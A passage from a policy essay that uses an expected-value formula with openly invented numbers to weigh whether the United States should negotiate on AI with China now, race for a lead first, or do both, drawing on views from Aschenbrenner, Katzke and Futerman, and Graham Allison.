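
### An illustration with invented numbers

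A simple comparison shows which disagreements matter most. All the numbers in it are invented. Let *qE* be the chance of a deal if Washington talks now, *qL* the chance of a deal once it has a large lead, and *s* the chance that it secures such a lead. Let *V* be the value of a deal, *c* the cost of talking now and *R* the added loss from racing, including a greater risk of war or of losing control of AI. Talking now is the better choice if

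*qE* × *V* − *c* > *s* × *qL* × *V* − *R*.

Suppose a deal is worth 100 and talking now has a downside of 2. The chance of a deal is 10 per cent now and 40 per cent after securing a lead, but the chance of securing the lead is only 40 per cent. Talking now is worth 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8. Trying to secure a lead first is worth 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16, minus the loss from racing. Talking now is therefore better only if that loss is greater than 8.

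Small changes in the other numbers can also reverse the result. With a racing loss of 10, the lead-first strategy is better if the chance of securing the lead rises from 40 per cent to just over 45. With a loss of 5, talking is better if the chance of an early deal rises from 10 per cent to just over 13. Nobody can estimate these chances that precisely, so anyone who confidently recommends either strategy must believe that at least one of the numbers is extreme.

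Katzke and Futerman believe the loss from racing is very large, while Aschenbrenner expects a comfortable lead to reduce it and make Beijing much more willing to sign. The commitment problem is a reason to doubt that *qL* is far above *qE*, and the American lead, which has averaged about seven months since 2023, is a reason to doubt that *s* is high. The formula slightly favours waiting, because it counts a late deal as equal in value to an early one even though some of the danger would already have passed. A lead may also lose its bargaining value, as Nixon found with multiple warheads.

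### Talking while staying ahead

The formula assumes that Washington has to choose, but it can talk while it builds its lead. It then pays both *c* and *R*, and it gets a deal if the early talks succeed or, failing that, if the later ones do. The combined strategy is worth

*qE* × *V* + (1 − *qE*) × *s* × *qL* × *V* − *c* − *R*.

With the same invented numbers, the results are:

| Strategy | Racing loss of 5 | Racing loss of 10 |
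|---|---|---|
| Talk now only | 8 | 8 |
| Lead first only | 11 | 6 |
| Both, with no interference | 17.4 | 12.4 |
| Both, if seeking a lead halves the chance of an early deal | 13.2 | 8.2 |
| Both, if talks halve the chance of securing a lead | 10.2 | 5.2 |

Doing both is best unless one strategy seriously damages the other. If talks do not reduce the chance of securing a lead, Washington should add them to the lead-first strategy whenever the chance of an early deal is above about 2.4 per cent, however large the racing loss. Adding a race to early talks is harder to justify. In this example, if neither strategy interferes with the other, it is worthwhile only when the racing loss is below 14.4, and someone who expects a war over AI would put the loss far above that.

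Experience so far suggests that seeking a lead and talking do interfere with each other, but only to a limited extent. The dispute over chips hurt the Geneva talks but did not prevent later ones, and the talks have probably had almost no effect on the American lead. A binding limit could reduce the lead more, while domestic safety rules might reduce it very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of American safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. This is a rough personal estimate that excludes a pause by the United States alone.

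Graham Allison, Kissinger's co-author on AI arms control, recommends both securing a lead and talking now. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, he found the American national security community virtually unanimous that the country must remain the leader in AI, but he still urges it to explore arms control with China. He recalls that each superpower would have preferred a nuclear monopoly and thought the next best thing was to be one of only two nuclear powers. They could therefore work together against the spread of nuclear weapons without settling which was ahead. Katzke and Futerman also accept that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

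The two strategies conflict most when the lead is supposed to be decisive. Washington can sell its companies' models around the world, protect their weights and stay some months ahead while it negotiates with Beijing over dangerous uses or incident warnings. But it can't credibly offer to forgo military dominance through AI while running a programme to achieve it. Chinese officials who read American essays about an "eternal 1991" may suspect such a programme exists even when it doesn't. American negotiators would need to explain how large a lead they want and what they would not do with it, and let Beijing check at least part of the answer.
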